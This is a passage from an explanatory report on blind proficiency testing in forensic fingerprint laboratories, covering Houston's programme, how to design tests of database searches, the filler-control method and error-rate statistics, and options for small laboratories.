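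In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider a scientific method's known or potential error rate. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that Houston's programme has put the laboratory on track to provide the necessary statistics. Collecting enough data could take a single laboratory a long time. To distinguish reliably between an error rate of 1 percent in declared tests and 2 percent in blind ones, researchers would need about 2,300 tests of each kind. At Houston's 2018 target of ten fingerprint comparison tests a month, the blind tests would take about 19 years.

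### What a test of database searches should contain

Houston's fingerprint tests use people whose prints are in the database. They are well suited to finding out whether examiners miss a true match, but the Mayfield error occurred when the true source was absent. A full set of tests would include at least four situations:

- The true source is near the top of the candidate list.
- The true source is on the list, but a convincing lookalike ranks higher.
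- The true source is not in the database, and the list contains a close non-match.
- The latent print is too unclear to support a conclusion.

The third situation is the hardest to create. Staff could make many latent prints from a volunteer who is not in the database, search them all and keep those for which the search returns a convincingly similar print from someone else. That person would be real, so the laboratory would have to stop any false identification before it reached the police. Copying the person's prints into a test database under a false name would be safer. The test should also use the same search software as casework, because a different algorithm may return different similar prints.

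A laboratory should show examiners the usual ranks and scores in some tests and hide them in others. If examiners falsely identified the same lookalikes more often when they could see the ranking, the laboratory would have direct evidence of automation bias among its staff.

The laboratory should report the results for each situation separately. It would need about 300 close non-matches without a false identification to be 95 percent confident that the error rate for such pairs was below 1 percent. If only one test in ten contained a close non-match, that would require about 3,000 tests. A single overall error rate would then mostly reflect the easier tests.

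### Hiding the suspect among fillers

The filler-control method builds a kind of test into a real case. The examiner receives the latent print with the suspect's exemplar and at least one filler, a print from someone who could not have left the latent print, and is not told which is which. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* compares this to an eyewitness line-up and suggests that it may help prevent confirmation bias. An examiner who has heard that the suspect confessed cannot easily favour the suspect's print without knowing which one it is.

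Fillers also reveal some mistakes. Suppose an innocent suspect's print appears with five fillers, and all six resemble the latent print equally. An examiner determined to find a match will choose a filler five times out of six, and the laboratory will know at once the choice is wrong. If examiners chose fillers in 5 percent of such cases, the laboratory could estimate that they wrongly identified the suspect in another 1 percent.

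An estimate based on filler errors will be too low when a database search supplied the suspect, because ordinary fillers will look less like the latent print than the suspect's print does. If examiners falsely identified the suspect in 20 percent of cases and each of the five fillers in 0.2 percent, the laboratory would see filler errors in 1 percent of cases. Dividing by five, it would estimate the risk to the suspect at 0.2 percent, which is 100 times too low.

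Using the other candidates from the same search would make the fillers more similar, but one of them might be the true source. Searching a separate collection of people who could not have touched the object would be better, as long as the collection was large enough to contain comparable lookalikes.

*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* reports an experiment on whether the method has this further benefit, but the participants were mock fingerprint examiners. Working examiners have years of practice and may respond differently to fillers, so the method also needs trials with them. Those trials should count missed matches, because an examiner who has six exemplars to compare may spend less time on each. They should include suspects found through database searches as well as suspects identified in other ways.

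### Small laboratories

Houston's experience suggests that the materials for blind tests often cost less than the staff who run them. In 2018 the laboratory spent $20 on supplies for blind fingerprint tests and $6,060 on commercial ones. Toxicology was the exception, at $28,901 for blind tests and $1,765 for commercial ones, because the laboratory had to buy blood samples with known alcohol levels. Five people worked on the blind testing programme, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff to maintain one.

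A laboratory with two fingerprint examiners can't spare two people to prepare mock cases for blind proficiency testing. Even if it could, the examiners would probably recognise a colleague's work and know which cases were unusual. Several laboratories could share a team that prepares the mock cases, but they would still need help from each local police force to get the cases into the evidence system.

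Sharing would also make the results more informative. A laboratory that completes 200 comparisons a year and tests 5 percent of them will have ten results. If all ten are correct, its true error rate could still be as high as 31 percent. Twenty such laboratories would have 200 results, and if all were correct, their combined error rate could be as high as 1.8 percent. That figure would describe only the group, however, so one poor laboratory among 19 good ones could go unnoticed.

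For blind verification, two laboratories could exchange unmarked images. They would have to include some exclusions and inconclusive results, or examiners would soon learn that every package contained a match. If the laboratories could check only a few cases, they could sensibly start with single identifications from database searches, because there is no second print that might reveal a mistake.

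A laboratory with only one examiner can still use case management. An evidence clerk can remove confessions and criminal records from a file by following a written list, and can refer doubtful items to a scientist at another laboratory. If the examiner attended the crime scene, nobody can withhold what he or she learned there, so the comparison should go to another laboratory whenever the result is likely to be disputed.
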